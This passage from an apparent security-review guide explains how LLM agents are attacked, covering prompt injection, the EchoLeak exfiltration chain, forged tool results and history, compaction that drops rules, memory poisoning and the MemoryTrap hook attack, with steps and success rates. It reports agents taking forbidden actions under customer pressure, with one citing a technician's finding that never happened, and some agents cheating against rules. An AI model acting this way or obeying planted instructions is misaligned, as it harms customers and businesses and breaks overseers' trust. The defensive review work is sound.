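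Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the planted instruction. In 9 of the 20 trials at the first position, it called no tools, so the instruction never reached it. The instruction apparently did reach it in the other 11, but zero successes in 11 trials is compatible with a true attack success rate as high as about a quarter.

Wording also mattered, probably more than Rashidi's analysis suggests. With the instruction in the first result, GPT-4o-mini complied in 15 of 20 trials when the text assigned the model a new role, 12 when the text invoked authority, 11 when the instruction was presented as helping the user, and 5 when it was a plain request. Rashidi reports no significant differences, but compared each style only with the authority wording. The same test on the highest and lowest counts, 15 and 5, gives a *p* value of about 0.004. The plain request still worked in a quarter of trials, so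 reviewers can't rely on dramatic language to identify an attack.

The limit on turns made almost no difference. At the first position, the attack succeeded in 60% of trials with a limit of three or five turns and in 65% with a limit of seven. The rates at the second and third positions did not change with the limit. (A summary chart in the same paper gives 10% for a limit of three, which contradicts the detailed results and the abstract.) Three turns were enough for every task, so the limits had little chance to affect the attack, and the result shouldn't be applied to agents that run for dozens of calls.

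### EchoLeak, from an email to a data leak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how researchers at the security company Aim found it. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions that seem meant for the employee. It never mentions AI, and Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts lets it through.
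2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question. Copilot searches for relevant text and retrieves the email together with internal material. The attacker has made this more likely by covering many common workplace topics in one long message.
3. The email includes an instruction to take the most sensitive information in the context and add it to a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot writes that address into its answer as the location of an image. Microsoft's filter removes outside links and images, but it doesn't recognise an alternative way of writing them.
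5. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list will fetch an outside address on request.
6. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server, and the secret arrives as part of the address.

The email also contained an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't list it as a source. The employee would at most have noticed a broken image.

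People call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but it worked only if the employee asked Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the message.

The sink was the display of Copilot's answer, which could send data out even though Copilot couldn't send email. A reviewer who listed only Copilot's tools might have missed this sink, so the inventory also needs to include what the user's software does with the agent's output, such as loading images.

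Ravia considers step 3 the clearest warning sign, because an email from outside the organisation referred to information that wasn't in the email. An ordinary supplier has no reason to mention the other documents in a reader's context, so such references are a better thing for reviewers to search for than the word "ignore".

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft began working on a fix by April and deployed one on its own servers in May, so customers didn't need to do anything. The public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on June 11. The paper also mentions changes that strip the overlooked link format and embedded images from external content, and reported options to keep external messages away from Copilot in some settings.

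They also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. The data left the system in the researchers' demonstration, which is good evidence that the whole path worked in a widely used product. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

### What researchers have found on the live web

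Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers first searched for familiar phrases addressed to AI systems, then used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

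Many of the genuine cases were pranks or attempts to influence how an AI system summarised a site. Others promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few aimed to steal data, and several contained commands to delete files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and found few signs of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

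The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or a large number. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. More importantly, a search for familiar phrases would miss an email like EchoLeak's, a forged author, or a false bank account. The low sophistication that Google observed may partly reflect what its search could detect.

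Forcepoint, another security company, published its own findings in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes text that Forcepoint's researchers found on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the aims included financial fraud, data destruction and theft of API keys, the credentials that programs use to access services.

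Both reports are evidence of attempted attacks, but demonstrating harm would take a record of an agent that read a hostile page and acted on its instructions. Sewani writes that an agent reading a poisoned page executes the instructions as legitimate commands, which is too strong as a general statement because models often refuse. The reports are reason enough for reviewers to treat any page on the open web as a possible source of hostile instructions, though they can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

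### Reading a tool result field by field

In the inventory, each tool got one mark as a source or a sink. Forged data calls for a closer look, because one result can contain fields with different authors. The shop's record tool might return these:

| Field | Who can write it | Later call that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer number | The shop's database | Every lookup and edit |
| Email address | The customer, or the agent through the edit tool | Send email |
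| Delivery notes | The customer | Issue refund, if the agent uses them to judge a complaint |
| Staff notes | Staff, or the agent | Issue refund, if a note grants an exception |
| Identity check passed | The shop's login system | Edit record and send email |

The reviewer fills in the second column from the code or the service's documentation, because a field's name can be misleading. In an email, for example, the sender usually chooses the display name, even though the mail system handles the address. The reviewer treats fields the agent can edit as cautiously as the agent's memory.

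Next, the reviewer compares what the service returned with the exact text that reached the model, to check whether the formatting preserved each field's origin. Suppose the record tool joins the fields into one block, one to a line. A customer could then write a delivery note that continues on a new line and looks like a passed identity check. The two fields are still separate in the database, where nothing is wrong, but in the model's context they differ only in the order of their lines.

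A result in valid JSON isn't necessarily safe either, since the forgeries in Choi and colleagues' tests also parsed as valid. The record of where data came from can also be lost at a later step. CaMeL, one of the defences they tested, labels untrusted data, but a bug dropped the label when a second model extracted values from a tool result. In that configuration, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded.

The reviewer should read the raw text of a page or email, not the rendered version. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test in which instructions hidden in an email's formatting took over an unprotected summariser in every run. Anyone checking that email in an ordinary mail program would have seen nothing unusual.

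To find which later call relies on a field, the reviewer starts at the sink and works back through its arguments. For a refund, the reviewer finds the fields that supplied the amount, the order number and the recipient. The conditions for the call matter as much as its arguments, because the agent may issue the refund only because it read that an identity check had passed, and a forged check never appears in the refund's arguments. The reviewer also traces totals and counts back to the items behind them, since one false item in a list changes the sum without altering any genuine entry.

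A forged field matters less if ordinary software looks up the value again before acting. If the email tool gets the identity check result directly from the login system, a false line in the delivery notes can still distort the agent's reply, but it can't release another customer's details. If the tool relies on the agent's report that the customer passed, the reviewer has found a route from a text box on the shop's website to the outgoing mail, and should record the delivery notes field as the start of that route.

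## Checking conversation history and its summaries

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the software stores the conversation and resends all of it each time, including the model's earlier replies. This history can mislead the model if a user made false claims in it, someone altered the stored copy, or a summary replaced it.

Each entry in the history has a role label, such as "user", "assistant" or "tool". Models give different weight to different roles, but software fills in the labels, and a model can't check whether it wrote a message labelled "assistant".

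### Pressure from a user over several turns

Users can influence later decisions without access to any stored data, because the model rereads their claims at every call. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents working for a fictional retailer, with 33 tools and a written policy. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a customer who wanted something the policy explicitly forbade, such as a refund sent to a new email address as store credit. The simulated customer couldn't see the policy, the tools or the tool calls. It began with a plausible story and changed its approach whenever the agent refused. If every approach failed, it asked for a permitted alternative, so the agent still had a legitimate task.

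Seventeen scenarios with nine versions each gave 153 attacks per model, and 207 related legitimate requests served as controls. The average failure rate of 39.3% includes both harmful actions and cases where the agent resisted the attack but then didn't complete the permitted request. The table separates the two. A few attacks and controls on Claude and Gemini could not be scored.

| Model | Called a forbidden tool under pressure | Called a forbidden tool in a control | Resisted, but left the permitted request unfinished |
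|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.9% | 6.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21.6% | 4.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 0% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.4% | 0% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 0% | 20.1% |
| Mean | 16.1% | 2.8% | 22.0% |

Another 1.2% of attacks led to an unauthorised change without a forbidden call. The last column hardly varies between models. Some agents may have stayed suspicious of the customer, but a few scenarios may also have been hard to complete under the scoring rules. The nine versions of each scenario differ mainly in names, orders and amounts, so the study has closer to 17 independent cases than 153. That makes small differences between models unreliable, though the gap between attacks and controls is believable.

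Making an attack more gradual didn't by itself make it more effective. For Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, splitting the same request into shorter messages lengthened the average conversation from 8.4 user turns to 12.1, and the failure rate fell from 42.2% to 39.9%. Across all six models, the failure rate was 20.3% against an older attack method that moves gradually from a harmless topic to the forbidden one, and 20.5% against a simulated customer with no set strategy. The stories in TACT-Bench probably caused more failures because their writers tailored them to each scenario.

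An unrelated, legitimate task at the start of the conversation had a larger effect, raising the average failure rate from 39.3% to 56.3%, although this total again includes unfinished requests. These conversations were about as long as the ones with shorter messages, so length doesn't explain the increase. Sending the policy again before the attack didn't help the two models tested this way (50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it). Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the increase to trust, which fits the results, though they didn't measure it directly. In one scenario, about credit after a purchase, failures rose from 7.4% to 90.8%, while in three others they fell slightly.

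Two of the conversations show what a reviewer might find in a log. In the first, DeepSeek-V3.2 twice refused to issue store credit because the account had no approval on file. The customer then claimed that a supervisor had approved it and that the agent's copy of the record might be out of date. The agent called the store credit tool to see whether the system would reject the request. The tool issued $129.99, and the agent told the customer that this proved the approval existed. In the second, Mistral Large 3 explained that a technician had to inspect a damaged sofa before the shop could replace it. The customer replied as if the inspection had already happened and told the agent to go ahead. The agent shipped a new sofa and entered a technician's finding as the reason, though no technician had visited.

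In both cases the customer's false claim ended up in the history in the agent's own words, which makes it look better supported than it was. When an agent refuses an action and later performs it, the reviewer should look for what changed in between. If the only new information is something the customer said, the agent had no better grounds for the action than when it refused. (Claude Opus 4.8 refused the same store credit story through fifteen user turns, then completed a permitted refund.)

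### Forged messages and tool results

Someone who can write to the stored history can add a reply the agent never gave or a result no tool returned, without having to persuade the agent of anything. The model would have no way to tell a forged result showing that a customer passed the identity check from a real one. Choi and colleagues tested attacks in which the forgery had to imitate a record from inside a text field. A forged entry in the stored history already has the right position and role label, so better formatting of tool results can't expose it.

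The simplest way to forge conversation history is through a web application that keeps the conversation in the customer's browser and sends all of it back with each new message, because the customer can edit the earlier messages before sending them. An attacker might also use a database that several services can write to, a feature that imports saved conversations, or a staff tool for correcting transcripts. Hashemi Rad and colleagues assumed that the tools and records were trustworthy, so their rates don't apply to forged history.

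### Threads with several participants

An attacker may not need to forge anything in a shared thread, because several people can legitimately write to the same history. The ATLAS entry *Thread* (AML.T0080.001) covers shared threads.

Suppose the shop uses its agent in a chat channel that includes staff and a dispatcher from an outside courier. The dispatcher writes that damage claims under $100 no longer need photographs. An hour later, a manager asks the agent to clear the day's claims. The agent follows the dispatcher's rule and uses the manager's permissions to pay several claims without photographs.

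If the software gives every participant the role "user", the model may be able to tell them apart only by a name in the message text, which participants may be able to imitate. The reviewer checks whether the history records each message's author in a separate field that participants can't edit. The reviewer also checks whose permissions the agent uses for each tool call, and whether a message deleted from the channel remains in the agent's stored history or in a summary of it.

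### How compaction works

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so agents compact long histories. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does it:

1. The software counts the tokens in the history and finds that they exceed a set threshold.
2. It sends the model the entire history with a fixed instruction to summarise it.
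3. The model writes the summary.
4. The software replaces the history with the summary. The system prompt comes back unchanged, because the software sends it with every call.
5. The agent continues from the summary. At the next compaction, the model summarises a history that already contains the earlier summary.

Other agents vary the method. Gemini CLI prompts the model for a summary in a fixed structure. Claude Code starts with steps that use less compute, such as shortening large tool results, and OpenCode can also remove old tool results separately. The full transcript often stays in storage, where a reviewer can read it, but the agent no longer works from it. Summarizing the full transcript again for every request would be too expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate $13 and at least 26 minutes per request for a session of 800,000 tokens on Claude Fable 5.

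In this invented session, a manager at the shop gives the agent a batch of damage claims:

| Before compaction | After compaction |
|---|---|
| The manager asks the agent to check 22 damage claims and refund those with photographs. | Goal: check 22 damage claims and refund those with photographs. |
| She tells it not to email any customer until she has approved the wording. | |
| The agent checks 14 claims and refunds 9. | Done: 14 claims checked, 9 refunded. |
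| | Next: check the other 8 claims, then email customers the outcome. |

The summary describes the work accurately, but its last step is the one the manager prohibited.

Tirmazi and colleagues' formal model helps explain why this happens. A function, Cond, turns the history *X* into a message of limited length, and a second function, Int, answers a later query *q* from that message alone, giving Int(Cond(*X*), *q*). The language model has to write Cond(*X*) before *q* arrives, so it has to predict what later requests will need. A prohibition is easy to leave out because it doesn't affect the work until the agent is about to do the prohibited thing.

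Long lists are especially likely to lose information when a conversation is summarized. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context, told Anthropic's compaction service that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list, and got answers close to random guessing. Few real lists are that long, but a list of approved payees still shouldn't be stored only in a conversation.

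### Lost rules and the tool calls that follow

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break a rule after compaction removes it. Each session began with a rule in the conversation history, continued with routine work, and ended with a request for the forbidden action. Five of the nine rules were specific to a company, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders. The other four were general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Chen ran 1,323 sessions on seven models. The tools were simulated, and a program checked whether the final call had the forbidden effect.

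The measure of decay is the difference between two probabilities of a violation:

Δ = *v*(*M*, [*C*(*H*); *r*]) − *v*(*M*, [*H*; *r*])

When models received a forbidden request with the full history, including the rule against it, none broke the rule. After one compaction of the history, they broke it in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when nobody had stated the rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Compaction raised the rate by 50 percentage points for company rules and by 6 for safety norms, which models often follow without being told.

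There is good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. Across ordinary compaction and two attack conditions, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Removing the rule from a summary by hand led GLM-5.1 to violate it 60% of the time, and putting it back reduced this to zero. GLM-5.1 also broke rules in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, but in only 7% with its own. A reviewer therefore needs to know which model writes the summaries as well as which one chooses the actions.

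The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved. They rose by 50 points when it was in a user's message, 45 when it was loaded from memory and 33 when it was in a tool result. Dropping old messages without any summary can be worse. With a component of Microsoft's AutoGen framework that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek broke the rule in all 20 runs.

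These conditions were demanding because the summaries were short and each session ended with a direct request for the forbidden action. When Chen allowed 300-word summaries, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke the rules in 7% of sessions. With 15-word summaries, 23% survived and agents broke the rules in 28% of sessions.

### Which rules disappear in real sessions

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat dataset. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and to judge whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries preserved 81% of the constraints. They lost 6.2% of feature requirements (what to build), 35.9% of process instructions (how to work) and 36.8% of exclusions (what not to do or touch). With a second judge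 from a different model family, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%.

An agent can often recover a lost feature requirement from the files it has written. But if the user asked it to stop for review between stages, or to leave a folder alone, that instruction may exist only in the conversation.

Salle and colleagues also studied agents rebuilding a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

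The studies differ a lot on how many rules survive compaction. Chen's judge found the rule in only 22% of compacted histories, and an earlier benchmark that Salle and colleagues cite reported about 17%. Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap. Chen used short summaries and included sessions under attack, while over a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements. For exclusions alone, survival in the real sessions was about 63%. With longer summaries, Chen's rate was 88%. Because survival depends so much on the length limit, a reviewer can't apply either study's rate to another system.

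The findings also differ on whether agents follow rules they can still see. In Chen's tests, agents never broke a rule that was still in the full history. In the program-building runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, when the rules were still visible, so lost rules can't explain why the cheating started. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead cause the loss, because an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in a summary. They didn't measure what happened after the rules disappeared from the 44 real sessions. If a harmful call follows a compaction, the reviewer should check whether the agent was breaking the rule before the compaction.

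### Lost rules and surviving hostile instructions

Compaction can also preserve text that the agent should never have trusted. Suppose a web page contained an instruction to copy all replies to an outside address. The summary might present this as a customer preference without mentioning the page, so the reviewer would see the instruction but not its source. A lost rule doesn't appear in the summary at all, so the evidence of it is in the earlier transcript. The two problems need separate findings even when one compaction causes both, because restoring the lost rule doesn't remove the hostile instruction.

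Hostile text can also cause a valid rule to disappear. Chen placed instructions in tool results for the summarising model to omit the policy. Across the seven models, the violation rate was 28%, slightly below the 30% for ordinary compaction, so the attack did not raise the rate on average. However, GLM-5.1's rate rose from 0% to 22%.

Chen then tried several wordings on three models and chose the most effective one for each. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 0% with the original wording to 65%. But the rate was already 40% when the same bulky document contained no request to omit anything, so the better wording added about 25 points. Chen's claim that the improved attack defeats every model is based on only these three. If the hostile text doesn't appear in the summary, the result looks like an ordinary omission, and reviewers can tell the difference only by checking the earlier transcript.

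A valid rule can also lose its effect while it is still in the context. Chen tested a setup that keeps rules outside the summary and reinserts them after each compaction. A recent message falsely claiming to be a policy update from the operator raised violations from 0% to 17%. Marking the original rule as one that conversation text couldn't override lowered the rate only to 10%. The model had no reliable way to tell a real update from a false one, because both arrived as text.

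### Who wrote the history, and what the summary kept

The reviewer first lists every person, service and client program that can add, change or delete entries in the stored history, then checks how the software assigns each message's role label. If the server accepts role labels from the customer's browser, the customer can submit messages labeled as the agent's. The software should base the label on the message's source, using "user" for messages that came through a logged-in user's channel and "tool" for output from tools the server itself ran.

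To look for forgeries, the reviewer compares each tool result in the history with the tool's own log, and each assistant message with the response the model service returned. Some mismatches aren't forgeries. OpenCode, for example, can replace old tool results with a short placeholder, so the reviewer first needs to know which changes the software makes automatically.

For each compaction, the reviewer compares the rules before and after it. Salle and colleagues' method is a useful model:

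1. List the rules still in force before the compaction, with an exact quotation and the position of the message for each.
2. Give a judge only this list and the summary, so that it can't fill gaps from the original conversation.
3. Mark each rule as preserved, dropped or contradicted. A rule counts as preserved only if an agent reading the summary alone would still know to follow it.

The method covers only what users said, so a security reviewer also adds rules from the operator, memory and policy documents. A language model can do most of the judging if a person checks a sample. For the three rules against cheating, one of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's answers, and the two agreed closely (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.80 and 0.96). In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge had marked a missing rule as preserved, so the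 summaries probably lost slightly more rules than reported. When time is short, the reviewer should check exclusions and process instructions first.

The reviewer then works back from the summary to the transcript. Each instruction, approval or completed check in the summary should trace to a transcript entry by someone entitled to write it. If it comes from a web page or a customer's claim, or has no source, the agent is relying on something nobody authorised. In the damage claims session, checking the transcript against the summary shows that the summary omits the ban on emailing customers. Working back from the summary, the reviewer traces the planned emails to the message that contained the ban, in which the manager allowed them only with her approval.

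## Checking saved memory and configuration files

A saved memory can affect sessions that begin weeks later, with different users and tasks, whereas a faulty summary affects the rest of one conversation. Configuration files can also affect later sessions, because many agents load them every time a session starts.

### The life of a stored note

The shop's false note about refunds without photographs began as one customer's claim in March and led to another customer's refund in April. It passed through six stages:

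| Stage | What happens to the note | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent reads the customer's claim | The March transcript, with the message's author |
| Selected | The agent, or a background program, picks the claim as worth keeping | A call to the memory tool, or the program's input and output |
| Rewritten | "A customer says the shop refunds" becomes "The shop refunds" | The text before and after, if the software keeps both |
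| Saved | The note enters the shared store | The entry, its time and the account that wrote it |
| Retrieved | A search in April returns the note | The search and its results |
| Acted on | The agent pays without asking for photographs | The refund call and the context before it |

Rewriting does the most damage to the evidence because it makes the customer's claim read like one of the shop's own rules in the saved note. The agent then has no obvious reason to doubt it in April.

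The April session may contain no hostile input. The second customer is honest, the order record is accurate, and the only false text comes from the shop's saved memory. A reviewer who checks April's messages, emails and web pages for planted text will find nothing. The false text originated in the March session, and the shop may have deleted that transcript by then.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two equations. If *U* is the input to a session and *M* is the stored memory, the writing mechanism *W* adds entries:

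*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

In a later session with input *U*′, the retrieval mechanism *R* selects entries and the model *G* produces the output:

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

The attacker controls part of *U*, such as one document, and nothing in *U*′, so any influence on the later session must pass through *M*′.

The evidence a write leaves depends on how the agent saves memories. Some agents save them with a tool call, which appears in the log. Others use a separate memory manager, a program that reads the conversation and extracts facts from it. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the manager received only the user's question and the agent's reply, so a planted claim had to appear in the reply before the manager could save it. A reviewer tracing such an entry would reach the agent's reply first and would still need to find the document the claim came from.

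### How often agents saved and used planted memories

In the attack that Pulipaka and colleagues call sleeper memory poisoning, text in a document induces the assistant to save a false memory about the user, which has no effect until a later conversation. The researchers paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 700 attacker goals. Of these, 500 concerned conversation, such as making the assistant favour a brand, and 200 concerned an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files. The researchers had one model propose wordings for the planted text and another criticise the failures, until they had a template that worked with many goals.

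They tested the later stages separately. For 400 of the goals, they started a new session in which the document was gone and only the memory remained. Half of the new requests were related to the memory and half weren't. These are the results for goals that concerned actions:

| Model | Saved through the agent's own memory tool | Saved by a separate manager | Acted on, once retrieved for a related request |
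|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved these memories but acted on 60% of them when they were already stored. Its resistance to saving them would therefore offer much less protection if another program or an earlier model had filled the memory. That resistance also depended on the content, since Sonnet saved 64.2% of the false memories about conversation.

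When five managers processed the same conversations, the share of planted memories they saved ranged from 24.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the figures in the middle column are probably too high for systems with a more cautious manager.

How often the planted memory was retrieved depended on the search method. A model that selected relevant memories retrieved it for 94% to 98% of related requests and at most 19% of unrelated ones. A search by similarity of meaning, which always returns a fixed number of entries, retrieved it for at least 98% of unrelated requests, even when it returned only five entries from a store of 40 to 60. Once the memory was in the context, agents acted on it in 6% to 17% of unrelated tasks.

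The attack succeeded from planting to action in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. Multiplying the rates for the separate stages isn't a safe way to estimate the overall risk, because for GPT-5.4 it gives about 79%, which is above that range. The 60–89% figure is the share acted on after retrieval, according to the paper's results, although its introduction presents it as a retrieval rate.

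Pulipaka and colleagues then tried 25 attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked, so the test shows that those attacks carried over to real products but gives little evidence of how often a new one would succeed.

A failed attempt may leave no visible warning, so a reviewer can't conclude from clean replies that nobody has tried. In tests with action goals where nothing was saved, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 61% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 2%. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognised the planted text in its reasoning but didn't mention it to the user.

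### Memories that change the choice of tool

Some planted memories give an agent reasons to use a tool but no explicit instruction to use it. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks where the agent should choose a safe tool (such as one that inspects a server's logs) over a legitimate but risky one (such as one that shuts the server down). The researchers added three records to a store of 300 harmless ones: a technical fact, an incident report and a policy recommendation. All three supported the risky tool without explicitly telling the agent to call it.

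The study used three benchmarks, each with three scenarios of 200 tasks. Ten models using Mem0, a widely used memory system, chose the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. The search returned at least one planted record in more than 90% of tasks.

The records worked partly because they seemed to confirm each other. In one set of tests, the mixture of record types led to the risky tool in 78.6% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for three records of the same type. A reviewer should therefore check whether records that agree have independent sources, since one person may have written all of them.

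In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues wrote the records directly into the store, which assumes the attacker already has write access. When they delivered the same content through ordinary conversation and let Mem0 process it, the success rate fell by an average of 9.9 percentage points. The rate also fell as the store filled up, to 43.1% with 2,000 harmless records.

The main results compare MemMorph with other attacks but not with a clean memory, so they don't show how often the agents would have chosen the risky tool anyway. That rate was probably low for some models, since on one benchmark a weaker attack got Claude Opus 4.1 to choose the risky tool in only 8.1% of tasks, compared with 84.7% for MemMorph. The paper also reports success above 67% with two other memory systems, but its table gives 56.8% and 59.5% on one of the benchmarks. The tests covered single tool choices, mostly by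 older models, and the attacker knew how the memory software processed records. An agent that works in several steps, with a person checking them, might recover from a bad choice.

Reading the records for suspicious wording isn't enough. When a separate model audited the memory, the attack still succeeded in 54.9% of tasks. Reviewers have a better chance if they check the records' claims against company sources. An incident report in memory should match an entry in the company's incident system, and a policy should match a document that an authorized person approved.

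### Why stored poison doesn't always lead to harm

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems by following planted text through a series of sessions. They added an instruction to one tool result in the first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks. The attacker's goals included sending a particular email and transferring $10 to a particular account. Each session started with an empty context, so the instruction could reach later sessions only through memory.

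The main comparison used 93 series of 3 to 35 sessions, with each series limited to one area, such as banking or travel. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. A stronger model had refined the planted text for each memory system, using separate practice tasks.

| Memory system | Series where the system stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions with the harmful action | Series with at least one such session |
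|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti stored the planted text every time but had the lowest rate of harmful actions. It keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In a banking series that Yang and colleagues inspected, the full record contained the instruction word for word, but the returned facts left it out. Graphiti retrieved some of the planted text in 30.6% of later sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30.4% of those, which gives the 9.3% in the table.

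Letta stored the instruction slightly more often with the original, unrefined text (98.9%) than with the refined text, but produced the harmful action in only 15.3% of later sessions. Refining the text raised retrieval from 64.9% to 72.2% of later sessions. It had a larger effect on how often the agent obeyed the instruction after retrieving it, which rose from 24% to 64%.

The model also matters. GLM-5.3-Flash with Letta retrieved the text in every later session and acted on it in 15.1% of them. GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti retrieved it in 38.1% of later sessions and acted on it in 0.3%. Graphiti had the lowest rate with all four models tested, but the order of the others changed between models. The five setups returned different amounts of memory to the agent, so the results don't isolate the effect of storage design.

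Existing memories can crowd out planted text. In another test, Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 50 harmless conversations before planting the instruction, and mixed tasks from all four areas. Letta stored the instruction in 96% of series but retrieved it in only 7.9% of later sessions, and the agent never acted on it. With Memora, the agent acted on the instruction in only 5.3% of later sessions, but 45.2% of series contained at least one harmful action. Reviewers therefore have reason to take a low rate per session seriously, because an agent may run hundreds of sessions while the instruction is stored.

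### MemoryTrap: from a cloned repository to the system prompt

An attacker can also change memory without persuading the model to save anything. Cisco demonstrated this on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an attack its researchers named MemoryTrap:

1. A developer copies a repository and asks Claude Code to set it up.
2. Claude Code offers to install the software packages that the project needs. The developer approves the command and accepts a dialog about trusting the project.
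3. The package manager, npm, runs a script during installation. This is a normal npm feature, and attackers have long used it to run their own code.
4. The script overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changes the global settings for hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. The hook in this attack ran before every prompt, and its output went into the context.
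5. In later sessions, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of the memory file into its system prompt, where the model gives them more authority than ordinary text.

The script also edited the user's shell settings so that memory would load even if the user had switched it off. The changes persisted after a restart and affected projects unrelated to the repository.

Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to start every reply with a fixed phrase, and the model complied each time. In a second test, a poisoned agent advised the user, without a security warning, to put a secret API key in a source file that would go into the shared repository. Cisco showed that the attack path worked but reported no success rate and no evidence that anyone had used it against real developers.

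In version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. This took away their special authority, but Cisco doesn't report any change to hooks or to which programs can write memory files. Anthropic held that scripts running under the user's account are allowed to change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

A hostile script with the user's permissions can already steal files or install other malware, so protecting one memory file wouldn't make the computer safe. But poisoned memory adds to the harm, because the bad advice stays there after the developer removes the package and looks like the agent's own opinion. An ordinary malware cleanup might miss it, since the file contains only text.

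OWASP's post on the case describes the change as the right fix for this path and raises the question of how many other tools trust their memory, hooks and local settings in the same way. The post's author worked on the Cisco research, so the post doesn't independently confirm the findings.

Hooks can be dangerous without an installation script. Check Point Research found that a repository's Claude Code configuration could define hooks that ran commands without explicit approval while the session looked normal. Reviewers need to check configuration files both for text they add to the context and for commands they start. A hook can do both, and its actions may not appear in a log of the model's tool calls because the model never requested them.

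### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft uses the term "AI recommendation poisoning" for the "remember this company" instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. Some prompts added whole passages of advertising.

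The companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made website tools marketed as a way to get more citations from AI systems.

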